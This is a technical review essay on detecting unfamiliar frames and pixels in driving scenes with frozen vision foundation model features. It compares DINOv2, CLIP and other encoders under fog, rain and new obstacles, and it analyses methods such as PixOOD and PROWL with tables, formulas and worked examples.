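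Other results are only weak evidence on whether detail matters. DINO's base model does better on Lost and Found with 8-pixel patches than with 16-pixel ones (0.45 against 0.55 with the mixture), and Keser and colleagues take this as a sign that finer patches help. But DINO's small model does about equally well with both, at 0.51 and 0.50. CLIP's RN50x64 takes 448-pixel inputs by default and is the best of the CLIP encoders on Lost and Found, but it is also by far the largest of CLIP's ResNets. The intermediate ResNets, with intermediate input sizes, do slightly worse than the smallest one. Running one encoder at several input sizes would show whether detail matters.

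### Obstacle or background?

It is a little surprising that frame scores work so well on Lost and Found when the obstacles are so small in the input. The scores may partly reflect the dataset's parking lots and industrial areas, since every familiar test frame comes from Cityscapes and every novel one from Lost and Found. A useful control would be to score frames from the same 13 locations without obstacles. If these scored as high as the frames with obstacles, the monitor would be detecting the location rather than the obstacles.

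The synthetic objects come closer to such a control because their backgrounds are Cityscapes scenes. Most encoders that did well on Lost and Found do worse here. The FPR95 of CLIP's RN50x64 with the mixture rises from 0.23 to 0.53, although its AUROC stays at 0.94, so most painted objects still stand out while a large minority look ordinary. For DINOv2's ViT-G with average similarity, the AUROC falls as well, from 0.90 to 0.79. These declines would be expected if the background had been helping on Lost and Found, but the painted objects may also be harder to detect.

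Grounding DINO's 0.02 on the synthetic objects also calls for caution, but for a different reason. A generative model can leave traces in texture or sharpness that no camera produces, and a flow on fine-grained features might detect those traces instead of the strange object. A control with ordinary objects painted into the images, such as a car where a car could be, would show how much the editing alone raises the score. Keser and colleagues interpret the result as robustness to both real and synthetic shifts, but without that control, the 0.16 on Lost and Found is the safer figure to quote for Grounding DINO.

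### New objects in new surroundings

When objects and surroundings change together, almost every encoder appears nearly perfect. With the mixture or the flow, Keser and colleagues report an FPR95 of 0 for CLIP's two best encoders on both SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track and the Indian Driving Dataset. DINOv2's two best encoders have values of 0 or 0.01, and Grounding DINO's values are at most 0.05. Only DINO does clearly worse, with 0.26 on the Indian images for ViT-B/16 and 0.07 to 0.12 for ViT-B/8.

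Keser and colleagues explain that two simultaneous shifts make a stronger deviation from the training data than one. This is true, but it doesn't show which part of the deviation affects the score. SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track and Lost and Found both show objects lying on the road, yet DINOv2 accepts as familiar at least 30% of the novel frames in Lost and Found and close to none in the obstacle track. The obstacles alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. The obstacle track is easier to distinguish from Cityscapes by its different cameras, road surfaces and surroundings, and by the darkness or snow in some frames.

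Most frames in the Indian Driving Dataset show ordinary traffic for the places where they were taken. An FPR95 of 0 means that a threshold set on German streets flags practically all of them, whether or not they contain anything dangerous. The flags correctly indicate that Indian roads are unfamiliar to a perception model trained only on Cityscapes, which an engineer would want to know before sending a car there. But a monitor that flags every frame doesn't help the driver identify which one contains a hazard. The scores may still rank the Indian frames usefully, which Keser and colleagues explore by filtering out the most unusual ones before segmentation.

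A stricter test would add ordinary Indian frames to the reference set and check whether frames with unusual objects still stand out. Keser and colleagues did something similar for bad weather by including ACDC's clear-weather images in the reference set. For the Indian roads and the obstacle track, they used only Cityscapes as the reference, so the near-zero error rates there are evidence that frozen features detect a new environment, but only weak evidence that they detect a new hazard within it.

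## Why can frozen features overlook fog, rain and darkness?

A frame monitor using DINOv2 tends to miss fog more often than a crate, even though fog changes nearly every pixel and shrinking the image doesn't hide it. With the mixture score, DINOv2's ViT-L accepts 84% of frames with dense synthetic fog as familiar, compared with 52% of the Lost and Found frames. An uninformative score would accept 95%.

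The table shows Keser and colleagues' weather results for one encoder from each family. Each cell gives the FPR95 with the mixture, then with the flow.

| Condition | DINOv2 ViT-L | DINO ViT-B/8 | CLIP RN50x64 | Grounding DINO Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light synthetic fog | 0.92, 0.88 | 0.72, 0.52 | 0.76, 0.67 | 0.79, 0.36 |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0.84, 0.70 | 0.35, 0.09 | 0.26, 0.21 | 0.17, 0 |
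| Synthetic lens flare | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.51, 0.33 | 0.62, 0.47 | 0.26, 0.05 |
| Synthetic rain on the lens | 0.56, 0.37 | 0.10, 0 | 0.01, 0.04 | 0, 0 |
| ACDC fog | 0.69, 0.59 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.16, 0.08 |
| ACDC night | 0.48, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.27 | 0.13, 0.23 | 0.10, 0.02 |
| ACDC rain | 0.83, 0.67 | 0.52, 0.58 | 0.26, 0.22 | 0.60, 0.35 |
| ACDC snow | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.38, 0.34 | 0.05, 0.03 | 0.24, 0.04 |

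The first four rows use altered Cityscapes images, so the streets and the camera stay the same. The ACDC rows use images of real bad weather, each paired with a clear image from the same location. The familiar and novel test frames therefore show the same places, a control that Lost and Found lacks.

Grounding DINO flags nearly every frame with synthetic raindrops on the lens, but with the mixture it misses 60% of the ACDC rain frames. Keser and colleagues explain that the ACDC images mostly show the after-effects of rain, such as wet roads. Good results on lens drops are therefore weak evidence that a monitor will detect a wet, reflective road.

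### How pretraining can hide the weather

A plausible explanation for DINOv2's results is invariance: the encoder gives an altered image nearly the same feature as the original. To see why its training might produce this for fog, consider the standard optical model. A pixel whose clear-weather colour is $J$, showing something at distance $d$, takes the colour

$$I=tJ+(1-t)A,\qquad t=e^{-\beta d}$$

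where $A$ is the colour of the fog and $\beta$ its density. Lowering the contrast of an image has almost the same effect. It replaces $J$ with $cJ+(1-c)m$, where $m$ is the average grey of the image and $c$ is the same for every pixel.

DINOv2's training randomly changes the colours of images, including their contrast and brightness. The student can match the teacher more closely by relying on shapes and textures that survive these changes, so its outputs depend less on overall contrast. The features are then likely to move less when fog lowers the contrast, which makes fog harder to detect with a novelty score that measures this movement. The same reasoning applies to darkness, which resembles a change in brightness, and to drops on the lens, which blur parts of the image.

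Fog and darkness only partly resemble changes in an image's contrast and brightness. In fog with an extinction coefficient of $\beta=0.02$ per metre, a car 25 metres away keeps about 61% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%, so no single contrast setting reproduces the effect. Night scenes also contain headlamps and lit windows, which a darkened daytime photograph doesn't have.

There are also reasons to expect the encoder to retain some information about weather. All crops of a foggy photograph are foggy, so recognising fog in a small crop helps the student predict the teacher's output for a large one. Training never pairs a foggy view of a street with a clear view of the same street. Oquab and colleagues also describe the loss as applying to the output of the head, so the feature that enters the head can keep information that the head discards.

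Even if training shrinks the effect of fog on the feature, some novelty scores may be unaffected. Suppose one coordinate records haziness, familiar frames vary along it with a standard deviation of 0.5, and dense fog shifts it by 3. If training shrinks this coordinate to a tenth of its original scale, the shift becomes 0.3, which hardly affects a Euclidean distance dominated by differences between streets. But the standard deviation also shrinks, to 0.05, so the shift is still six standard deviations and the Mahalanobis distance is unchanged. The Mahalanobis distance would miss the fog only if the encoder did more than shrink the signal, such as mixing it with differences that are common among familiar frames.

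This seems to have happened in DINOv2's ViT-L. In dense fog, its FPR95 is 0.85 with average similarity and 0.84 with the mixture, so accounting for the spread in each direction barely helps. The flow lowers it to 0.70, which suggests that the features retain some information about fog in a form that the simpler scores don't detect. For DINO's ViT-B/8, the FPR95 is 0.34 with average similarity, 0.35 with the mixture and 0.09 with the flow.

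### Is invariance the right explanation?

DINO is trained with image alterations similar to DINOv2's, but its vision transformers miss dense fog less often. However, DINO's ResNet-50, with the same kind of training, has an FPR95 of 0.73 with the mixture and 0.84 with the flow. How often a model misses dense fog evidently depends a lot on its architecture, not only on the alterations.

Comparing DINOv2's own four models is more informative, because they differ greatly in how often they miss real fog even though all four learned from the same image collection. Oquab and colleagues trained the largest, ViT-G, from scratch and then trained the three smaller ones to match its outputs.

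Oquab and colleagues test something close to this invariance on AmsterTime, which contains archival photographs of Amsterdam and recent street views of the same places. For each query image, the test ranks the other images by the cosine similarity of their features to the query's and checks whether the matching place comes near the top. A high score means the distance between features depends more on the place than on the look of the photograph. The next table lists these scores beside the FPR95 for ACDC fog.

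| DINOv2 model | AmsterTime score | Average similarity | Mixture | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 43.5 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| ViT-L | 50.0 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The four models rank in the same order in every column. The better a model matches places across changes in appearance, the more fog it misses, as the invariance explanation predicts. But with only four models, two unrelated rankings would agree by chance one time in 24. The pattern also fails for ACDC night, where ViT-S has the highest FPR95 of the four with the mixture (0.63) and ViT-G the lowest (0.31).

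Feature length is unlikely to be the main cause. Larger models could do worse because a large covariance matrix is hard to estimate, but average similarity doesn't use a covariance matrix and ranks the models in the same order.

Robustness on ImageNet-C is also evidence for invariance, but weaker evidence than AmsterTime's rankings by distance. ImageNet-C adds artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to photographs. With a simple classifier on frozen features, Oquab and colleagues report error scores of 54.4 for ViT-S, 42.7 for ViT-B, 31.5 for ViT-L and 28.2 for ViT-G, compared with 56.6 for DINO's ViT-B/8. The evidence is weaker because a classifier can stay accurate by ignoring the parts of a feature that fog disturbs, while a novelty score that uses the whole feature would still change.

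The results by size also qualify the contrast between DINO and DINOv2. The benchmark's main table shows only DINOv2's ViT-L and ViT-G, as the family's two best encoders, but they are its two worst in real fog. DINOv2's ViT-S, with an FPR95 of 0.23 in real fog, beats every DINO encoder there under every score Keser and colleagues tried. Among the base-sized models, DINO's ViT-B/16 is clearly better than DINOv2's ViT-B in dense synthetic fog (0.31 against 0.66 with the mixture, 0.34 against 0.48 with the flow). In real fog the two perform similarly (0.43 against 0.46 with the mixture, 0.50 against 0.44 with the flow). I would therefore limit the claim that DINOv2 overlooks fog to its larger models and to synthetic fog.

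CLIP's ViT-L/14, which has the same large transformer and patch size as DINOv2's, has an FPR95 of 0.02 and 0.03 in ACDC fog, compared with 0.69 and 0.59 for DINOv2. This fits the invariance explanation, because CLIP's training alters images much less, mainly by random cropping. But CLIP also learns from captions that mention fog, snow and night, so its training directly rewards representing them. The comparison can't separate the effect of milder image changes from that of captions, or either of them from the effect of different pretraining images.

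The choice of feature may also matter. Grounding DINO's feature joins the outputs of three layers, and earlier layers usually keep more local detail, such as texture and contrast, than the last one. One could test this directly by computing the same scores on DINOv2's earlier layers and on its patch features. If fog scored as novel there, the problem would be the choice of feature, and an engineer could fix it without changing encoders.

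Broad pretraining doesn't seem necessary for detecting weather. In dense fog, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels has an FPR95 of 0.28 and 0.25, while CLIP's ResNet-50 has 0.47 and 0.23. (The benchmark's comparison table lists 0.53 for CLIP with the flow, but its full results list that value for the SVM.) With synthetic rain and a flow, the ImageNet-trained ViT-L/16 has 0.07 and DINOv2's ViT-L has 0.37. Keser and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet features are sufficient for environmental changes and that the advantage of foundation models is in detecting new objects.

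### Did DINOv2 train on the test datasets?

A competing explanation is that DINOv2 may miss bad weather because its training data included the images used to test it. Keser and colleagues say in their supplement that DINOv2 was trained on both Cityscapes and ACDC, which would make this possible. The data table that Oquab and colleagues published doesn't support that statement.

The table lists the 2,975 Cityscapes training images only as queries for finding similar web images, not as training data for the model. Oquab and colleagues sorted a large pool of web images into 100,000 clusters of similar pictures. For a small query dataset such as Cityscapes, they took 10,000 images from each cluster that matched more than three of the dataset's images. This produced 1.39 million candidates for Cityscapes, of which they kept one million for the corpus. They also removed web images that closely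 resembled the training or test images of their evaluation datasets, including Cityscapes.

ACDC doesn't appear in the table, either as training data or as a query. Some of its images could in principle have come in through the web crawl, but nothing in the table indicates that they did. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reprints the table and describes the corpus as closely matched to the standard tests of computer vision. That description is fair, but a corpus can resemble a test set without including it.

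DINOv2 did train on other driving images. Its corpus includes all 1.43 million training images of Mapillary SLS, a street-level collection made for recognising places over long periods, and a million web images similar to those in KITTI, another driving dataset. Together with the Cityscapes lookalikes, these make up about 2.4% of the 142 million images. Given its purpose, Mapillary SLS probably includes varied weather, so DINOv2 may well have trained on many wet or dark streets.

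Training the encoder on foggy streets can change the layout of the feature space, but it doesn't directly make fog count as normal, because the reference set alone defines what is normal. The training might make fog harder to detect if the encoder learns to give a car in fog nearly the same feature as a car on a clear day. It could equally make fog easier to detect if the encoder learns to represent fog as a separate property.

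Exposure also can't explain why, with the mixture, ViT-L misses three times as much real fog as ViT-S, since both learned from the same corpus. It may still explain differences between DINOv2 and DINO, which learned from ImageNet alone. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* describes Web-DINO models, which use DINO-style training on a less curated web collection. Running the weather tests on them could help show how much DINOv2's choice of images matters, although the Web-DINO models also differ in size.

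### What a missed foggy frame means for the car

Giving a street the same feature in fog and in sunshine is useful for most purposes, but it can be dangerous in a monitor because the perception model may be less robust to fog. If fog degrades the output of a segmentation model trained only on Cityscapes but barely changes the monitor's features, the monitor raises no alarm.

Suppose a car records 1,000 frames in dense fog and its perception model makes serious errors on 400 of them. A monitor using DINOv2's ViT-L with the flow accepts about 700 frames as familiar. If its score is unrelated to the errors, about 280 of the 400 bad frames pass without an alarm. Fewer would pass if the errors occurred mainly in the thickest fog and those frames also had the highest scores. A monitor using Grounding DINO's Swin-B with the flow would flag nearly all 1,000 frames, including both the 400 with serious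 errors and the 600 that the perception model handled well.

A low FPR95 in fog is therefore not always desirable. A perception model built on DINOv2 may handle light fog about as well as the monitor's encoder does, so accepting those frames could be correct. Accepting them is much riskier if the perception model is a small convolutional network trained on clear days. Keser and colleagues don't measure segmentation accuracy in fog, rain or darkness, so their weather results show which shifts each encoder detects, but not which missed frames would have caused errors.

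No encoder in the benchmark is best in every condition. Grounding DINO leads in dense synthetic fog, but in ACDC rain its best FPR95 is 0.34, while CLIP's RN50x64 with the SVM reaches 0.14. An engineer could combine encoders, but this would take more computation and probably produce more false alarms. Simpler methods work for some conditions. Average brightness is enough to tell night from day, and many cars already carry a rain sensor. An engineer could also use gradient-based scores from the segmentation model itself, which detect dense synthetic fog very well.

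## How are unfamiliar pixels found with frozen features?

A frame monitor can warn that something in view is unfamiliar, but a car also needs to know where the object is to steer around it. The simplest way to locate it is to score every patch by its distance to the closest stored patch from normal images. Damm and colleagues do this for factory inspection in AnomalyDINO. With one flawless reference image per product, their method distinguishes images of defective parts from images of flawless ones with an AUROC of 96.6% on MVTec-AD, a dataset covering fifteen kinds of object and surface.

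On VisA, a second dataset that includes images with several objects or complex structures, the AUROC is 87.4% with one reference image and 94.8% with sixteen. A few defect-free images can't show every way a background may vary, so Damm and colleagues mask out the background where this works and look for defects only on the part. The method targets low-level defects such as scratches, not the appearance of a new kind of object.

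Street scenes are harder because they have no single part to cut out, as hedges, walls and parked cars must all count as normal wherever they appear. Patches within one class also differ a lot, such as a car's wheel and its windscreen. Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a detector can mistake an ordinary object, such as a bicycle, for an unknown one when its class is rare in the training images.

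Storage is also a problem. At 1,792 × 896 pixels, a Cityscapes image has 128 × 64 = 8,192 patches, so the 2,975 training images contain about 24 million. With 1,024 four-byte numbers per patch, their features would fill about 100 gigabytes. A small store keeps the search manageable but doesn't cover everything normal, so some normal patches are flagged. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), which matches patches in simulated driving scenes, handles this noise by deleting small isolated groups of flagged patches, which could also delete a distant crate.

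### PixOOD: two numbers per patch and class

*PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) replaces the store of patches with prototypes and adds a small classifier trained on driving labels. It uses a frozen DINOv2 ViT-L as its encoder. It resizes each image to 1,792 pixels on the longer side, so a crate 40 pixels across in a Cityscapes image becomes about two and a half patches wide.

The classifier is a two-layer network. It takes a patch's 1,024 feature values and outputs one logit, a raw score before the softmax, for each of the 19 Cityscapes classes.

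The next step summarises each class with up to 1,000 prototypes. Vojíř and colleagues leave out patches in which no class covers more than 90% of the pixels, such as those on the edge between road and sidewalk. The standard way to place prototypes is K-means, which minimises the average squared distance from each patch to its closest prototype. Squaring gives outlying patches so much influence that many prototypes drift towards isolated points. PixOOD minimises a different loss, separately for each class:

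$$L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\left(\frac{d(x_i,c_k)}{\beta_k}+\log\beta_k\right),\qquad w_{ik}=\frac{e^{-d(x_i,c_k)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d(x_i,c_j)/\tau}}$$

Here $d(x_i,c_k)$ is the plain distance from patch $i$ to prototype $k$, and $w_{ik}$ is the share of the patch assigned to that prototype. The temperature $\tau$ falls from 2.0 to 0.5 during training, so each patch influences several prototypes at first and mostly the closest one later.

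The scale $\beta_k$ adapts each prototype to the density of patches around it. For fixed shares, the best $\beta_k$ is the average distance from the prototype to its patches. Substituting this value leaves a loss term that grows with the logarithm of that distance. Shrinking the average distance from 20 to 10 in a sparse region therefore lowers the loss per patch by the same amount as shrinking it from 2 to 1 in a dense one. Without the scale, the reduction in the sparse region would count ten times as much, and the region would attract more prototypes. Training also moves any prototype that represents very few patches to a randomly chosen patch.

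A patch now has two numbers for each class $c$: its logit $\ell_c$ and its distance $d_c$ to the closest prototype of that class. Two numbers are much easier to model than 1,024, since the covariance matrix of the pair $z_c=(\ell_c,d_c)$ has only three distinct entries.

For each class, Vojíř and colleagues fit a Gaussian to the pairs from that class's training patches. A second Gaussian, centred on zero and very broad, represents unfamiliar patches. No anomalies go into it, so it is an assumption about what unfamiliar patches look like. The method then computes the likelihood ratio:

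$$r_c=\frac{p(z_c\mid\text{familiar patch of class }c)}{p(z_c\mid\text{unfamiliar patch})}$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma makes this ratio a natural choice. If both densities are correct, a threshold on the ratio accepts the fewest unfamiliar patches of any rule that rejects the same share of familiar ones. Vojíř and colleagues take this step from GROOD, an earlier method for whole images.

Ratios for different classes aren't on the same scale, so PixOOD converts each one into $F_c(r_c)$, the share of familiar patches of class $c$ whose ratio is no higher. The final score is 1 minus the best class value:

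$$s=1-\max_c F_c(r_c)$$

A patch scores high when, as *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) puts it, "no known class can plausibly explain it".

### One patch worked through

Suppose a patch shows part of a crate on the road. For each of three classes, the table lists invented numbers for the mean and standard deviation of familiar patches and for the crate patch's value.

| Class | Familiar logits | Patch's logit | Familiar distances | Patch's distance | $F_c$ |
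|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 12 ± 2 | 6 | 20 ± 4 | 32 | 0.0001 |
| Sidewalk | 10 ± 2 | 6 | 22 ± 4 | 30 | 0.018 |
| Wall | 10 ± 2 | 7 | 26 ± 4 | 28 | 0.29 |

For simplicity, we assume that logits and distances are uncorrelated and that the broad Gaussian is nearly flat in this region. The ratio then ranks patches by their Mahalanobis distance $d_M$ from the class mean, and in two dimensions the share of a Gaussian that lies further out is $e^{-d_M^2/2}$. For the road class, the patch is 3 standard deviations from the mean in both numbers, so $d_M^2=9+9=18$ and $F=e^{-9}\approx0.0001$. For sidewalk, it is 2 away in both, so $F=e^{-4}\approx0.018$. For wall, it is 1.5 and 0.5 away, so $F=e^{-1.25}\approx0.29$.

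If only road and sidewalk count as familiar, the score is 1 − 0.018 = 0.982, and a threshold of 0.95 flags the patch. If walls count too, the score drops to 0.71 and the crate is not flagged because it resembles a wall.

A threshold of 0.95 should reject 5% of the familiar patches of each class. In the formulas of Vojíř and colleagues, this share is an integral over the fitted Gaussian, so it's correct only if the Gaussian fits. They also calibrate on the training images, where the classifier may give higher logits than on new images of the same kind. If so, more than 5% of new familiar patches would exceed the threshold.

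The Gaussian also treats a patch as anomalous if it is unusually close to a prototype. In the example, a road patch lying exactly on a prototype would score as highly anomalous, because it would be 5 standard deviations below the mean distance. This probably matters little in practice, because few patches come that close to a prototype in 1,024 dimensions.

Only the encoder in PixOOD is frozen. The classifier, prototypes, Gaussians and calibration all come from Cityscapes images with pixel labels, but none requires examples of anomalies.

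### What each part contributes

According to an October 2024 notice on Vojíř and colleagues' code page, a bug fix improved the results, so earlier tables are outdated. The journal version has the later results and compares the full method with reduced versions of it. The next table gives averages over three road datasets, counting only pixels in the road region.

| Version | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
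| Classifier confidence alone | 73.93 | 6.93 |
| Distance to closest prototype alone | 81.10 | 5.65 |
| Full method, one mean per class | 88.14 | 3.49 |
| Full method, linear classifier | 92.36 | 2.38 |
| Full method, 200 prototypes per class | 94.11 | 1.82 |
| Full method, 1,000 prototypes per class | 94.80 | 1.64 |

The second row, the closest to a plain novelty score on frozen features, is almost 14 AP points below the full method. The number of prototypes matters less than one might expect. A single mean per class, combined with the classifier and decision rule, beats 1,000 prototypes used alone, and going from 200 to 1,000 prototypes adds less than a point.

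Some of the gap, however, may come from the classes each method uses. The classifier's confidence depends on all 19 classes, while the full method in this table compares each patch only with road and sidewalk. Vojíř and colleagues varied which classes count as familiar and found a large effect. The whole-image column averages two of the three datasets.

| Familiar classes | AP, road region | AP, whole image |
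|---|---|---|
| Road | 90.77 | 25.79 |
| Road and sidewalk | 94.80 | 25.82 |
| All 19, best class value | 72.85 | 51.61 |
| All 19, one joint model | 87.08 | 76.75 |

Adding sidewalk to road helps because the two classes share long borders, where a patch often contains both. Adding the other 17 classes hurts in the road region. Taking the best value over more classes can only lower a patch's score, so the harm comes from anomalies that resemble one of those classes, like the crate that resembled a wall.

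The version with road and sidewalk in effect tests whether a patch looks like ground. It would flag an ordinary car as readily as a crate, which is why its AP falls sharply over the whole image. To use it, the monitor needs another source, such as a map or the perception model itself, to locate the road and identify ordinary traffic on it.

The joint model avoids this by describing each patch with its highest logit for any class and its distance to the closest prototype of any class, then fitting one Gaussian to all training patches. It's the best version for the whole image, but it is no longer calibrated for each class. If bicycles make up 1% of the familiar patches, a monitor set to reject 5% of all patches could reject every bicycle patch and still meet its target.

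Patch size limits accuracy too. PixOOD interpolates the features to a finer grid before scoring, which raises the AP in the road region from 92.14 to 94.80. Most of the gain comes from doubling the resolution, and finer grids take more computation.

### PixOOD on the public benchmarks

On the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the version with road and sidewalk has an AP of 88.90 and an FPR95 of 0.30%. On the filtered version of Lost and Found, its AP is 85.07 and its FPR95 is 4.46%. The joint model's AP is only 82.61 on the obstacle track and 64.16 on the filtered Lost and Found, so a good part of the published accuracy depends on prior knowledge that only the road matters. Shoeb and colleagues rank PixOOD first by AP on the filtered Lost and Found images, but their survey's table leaves out NFlowJS, which Vojíř and colleagues list with an AP of 89.28.

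On the anomaly track, which covers the whole image, PixOOD does worse than its best competitors. The joint model has an AP of 86.00, while UNO, a method based on a mask-predicting segmentation network, has 96.10 without a separate outlier dataset. Vojíř and colleagues explain that PixOOD flags mountains, forests and unusual versions of familiar objects, such as an open convertible, which aren't in Cityscapes but which the benchmark doesn't label as anomalies. Flagging a mountain is correct if the purpose is to find things that a perception model trained on Cityscapes hasn't seen, but it's an error if the purpose is to decide when a car should brake.

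PixOOD transfers well to new streets when it considers only the road. On the static part of ISSU, a benchmark of Indian driving scenes, its AP in the road region is 93.1 when Vojíř and colleagues fit it to Indian images and 92.3 when they fit it to Cityscapes. RbA, which is built on a mask-predicting network and trained with outlier data, falls from 95.8 to 76.1. The frame scores, by contrast, flagged almost every Indian image, so much of what makes an Indian street look unfamiliar is apparently outside the road surface. PixOOD's joint model, which judges the whole image, does lose almost half its AP (from 50.5 to 26.6).

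A detector can have high average precision over pixels and still outline objects poorly. The obstacle benchmarks therefore also report an object-level F1. This treats each connected region as one object, counts it as found if its overlap with the true region passes a threshold, and averages the result over several thresholds. PixOOD's F1 is only 50.82 on the obstacle track and 44.41 on Lost and Found. It scores each location independently of its neighbours, so it leaves holes in large objects and produces stray false alarms in cluttered scenes.

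PixOOD can also miss an object made of familiar parts. In factory images, it misses switched cables because each cable looks normal by itself. The detector of Hölle and colleagues, which also uses DINOv2 patches, has a similar problem on roads. It only partly marks tyres and trailers because similar parts appear on vehicles in Cityscapes. A monitor that accepts all 19 classes could therefore miss a loose tyre in the lane, though a test for road and sidewalk might still flag it.

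### PROWL: a few examples and object masks

Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Dino*, use far fewer labels. Their method, PROWL, takes 5 to 20 labelled objects of each Cityscapes class and averages the DINOv2 features inside each object's outline, which gives one prototype per object. It uses the smallest DINOv2 model and trains nothing on driving images. For each location $x$ in a new image, it finds the highest cosine similarity to any prototype of any class:

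$$v(x)=\max_{c,l}\ \cos(f_x,p_{c,l})$$

where $f_x$ is the feature at $x$ and $p_{c,l}$ is prototype $l$ of class $c$. PROWL then rescales the similarity and reverses it, so that a high value means an unfamiliar pixel:

$$w(x)=1-\frac{v(x)-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}$$

By default, the method flags pixels with $w>0.55$. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues define $v$ for each test image, so as written the minimum and maximum come from that image alone. The least familiar pixel in every image therefore scores exactly 1, even if the street is empty and ordinary.

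If the similarities in an ordinary image run from 0.80 to 0.95, PROWL flags everything below 0.8675, including normal sidewalk at 0.80. If a crate with a similarity of 0.30 then appears, the cut-off drops to 0.5925 and the same sidewalk, now with a score of 0.23, is no longer flagged. The score compares pixels within an image but doesn't measure novelty in absolute terms, so a monitor that used it alone would raise an alarm on every frame. Fixing the minimum and maximum in advance from ordinary driving images would avoid this.

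PROWL can also use object masks from a second network, either STEGO or CutLER. STEGO groups features from the original DINO into segments, while CutLER, trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, outlines foreground objects. When PROWL flags most of the pixels in a mask, it marks the whole mask as unknown. The table shows the AP of the three versions. RoadObstacle and RoadAnomaly are the two tracks of SegmentMeIfYouCan, and Fishyscapes Static is the synthetic part of Fishyscapes.

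| Version | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features alone | 11.10 | 45.98 | 61.08 |
| With STEGO masks | 40.15 | 53.97 | 45.60 |
| With CutLER masks | 73.53 | 75.25 | 70.27 |

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues observe that PROWL finds most of the obstacles in RoadObstacle even without masks, but also flags a lot of background. Because obstacle pixels are so rare, flagging even a modest share of the background greatly lowers precision. CutLER removes most of this background by restricting the candidates to regions that look like separate objects, which explains the rise from 11.10 to 73.53. The features are then needed only to determine whether an object matches a known class, which is easier than judging every pixel.

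Much of the final accuracy may thus come from CutLER. One could check this by marking every CutLER mask on the road as unknown, without using the prototypes. If accuracy stayed nearly as high, the DINOv2 features would be contributing little.

PROWL uses frozen patch features crudely, so its result doesn't show that they are poor at marking obstacles in general. Rescaling each image separately also distorts the AP, which pools pixels from all images, because the least familiar background in one image can rank above an obstacle in another. Averaging over an object discards the variety within it, as averaging over whole frames does, so a familiar wheel may match the car prototype poorly. This averaging probably does hurt detection, since PixOOD loses almost 7 points of AP when it uses a single mean per class.

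PROWL treats anything missing from its list of classes as unfamiliar. In a test on railway scenes, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues listed six classes, leaving out vegetation and buildings, so PROWL without masks flagged both. The overlap between flagged and true anomalous pixels was 8%, compared with 83% when PROWL used CutLER masks.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with PixOOD's. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues report results only for the benchmark images with public labels (ten validation images for RoadAnomaly). They also give the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95% or at the highest true positive rate the method reaches. The method can't flag an object that CutLER doesn't outline, whatever the threshold, so it may have a low false positive rate and still miss many pixels.

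In *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues score only whole segments. They get both the outlines and the features from Segment Anything, a foundation model for outlining objects, and compare each segment with 10,000 stored features of free road and 10,000 of labelled obstacles. This appears to be the method listed as LR in the survey by Shoeb and colleagues, with an object-level F1 of 78.40 on the obstacle track, compared with 50.82 for PixOOD. Scoring only segments could explain LR's FPR95 of 100% on Lost and Found, since no useful threshold can catch obstacle pixels that lie outside every candidate segment.

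### Outlier training and the choice of layer

Hölle and colleagues also keep DINOv2 frozen but train their monitor on examples of unfamiliar objects. They cut objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and paste them into Cityscapes images. A small network then learns to tell patches of pasted objects from patches of the street. If $p$ is the network's probability that a patch belongs to a pasted object, and both groups have equal weight, then $p/(1-p)$ estimates the ratio of the density of outlier features to that of familiar ones. This method therefore learns the outlier density from the pasted objects, whereas PixOOD has to assume it.

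Hölle and colleagues compared features from layers 1, 6, 12, 16, 21 and 24 of the 24-layer ViT-L encoder. Layers 16 and 21 did best, and the team chose 21. They attribute the weaker results of layers 1, 6 and 12 to a lack of semantic content and describe the last layer as less informative for this task. A plausible reason is that pretraining shapes the last layer most directly to match the teacher's output, so it loses detail that helps separate a strange object from its surroundings.

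The comparison is weak evidence for a general rule. It uses the ten validation images from SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, which PROWL also used, and these mostly show animals and odd vehicles rather than small debris. Hölle and colleagues also trained a network for each layer, so the results show how much a trained network can extract from that layer. A nearest-neighbour score, which can't learn to ignore irrelevant parts of a feature, might do best with a different layer. Still, a monitor builder should test several layers before choosing the last.

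Pasted objects can't represent everything that might fall onto a road, and an ordinary classifier tends to be overconfident on inputs unlike either group. Hölle and colleagues therefore have the network output an amount of evidence for each side, $e_{\text{out}}$ and $e_{\text{in}}$, and use the ratio

$$\frac{e_{\text{out}}+1}{e_{\text{in}}+1}$$

With evidence of 8 and 1, the ratio is 9/2 = 4.5. With 0.2 and 0.1, it is 1.2/1.1 ≈ 1.09, close to neutral because there's little evidence either way. This change lowers the average FPR95 over five datasets from 4.41% to 2.50%.

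It also means that a more novel object can score lower than a less novel one. An object unlike both the street and the pasted objects gets a ratio near 1, while an object that resembles something in COCO gets a higher ratio. The detector can still separate the first object from ordinary road, whose ratio should be well below 1, but only if the threshold is low enough.

Training with outlier data can greatly improve detection. In a segmentation network built on a DINOv2 encoder, Shoeb and colleagues scored each pixel by its entropy, which measures how evenly the network spreads probability over the classes. Training with COCO objects as outliers raised the average precision of this score from 42.73 to 81.51 on the obstacle track and from 36.87 to 85.42 on Lost and Found. Vojíř and colleagues object that such training relies on assumptions about what anomalies will look like, which defeats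 the purpose of detecting the unexpected.

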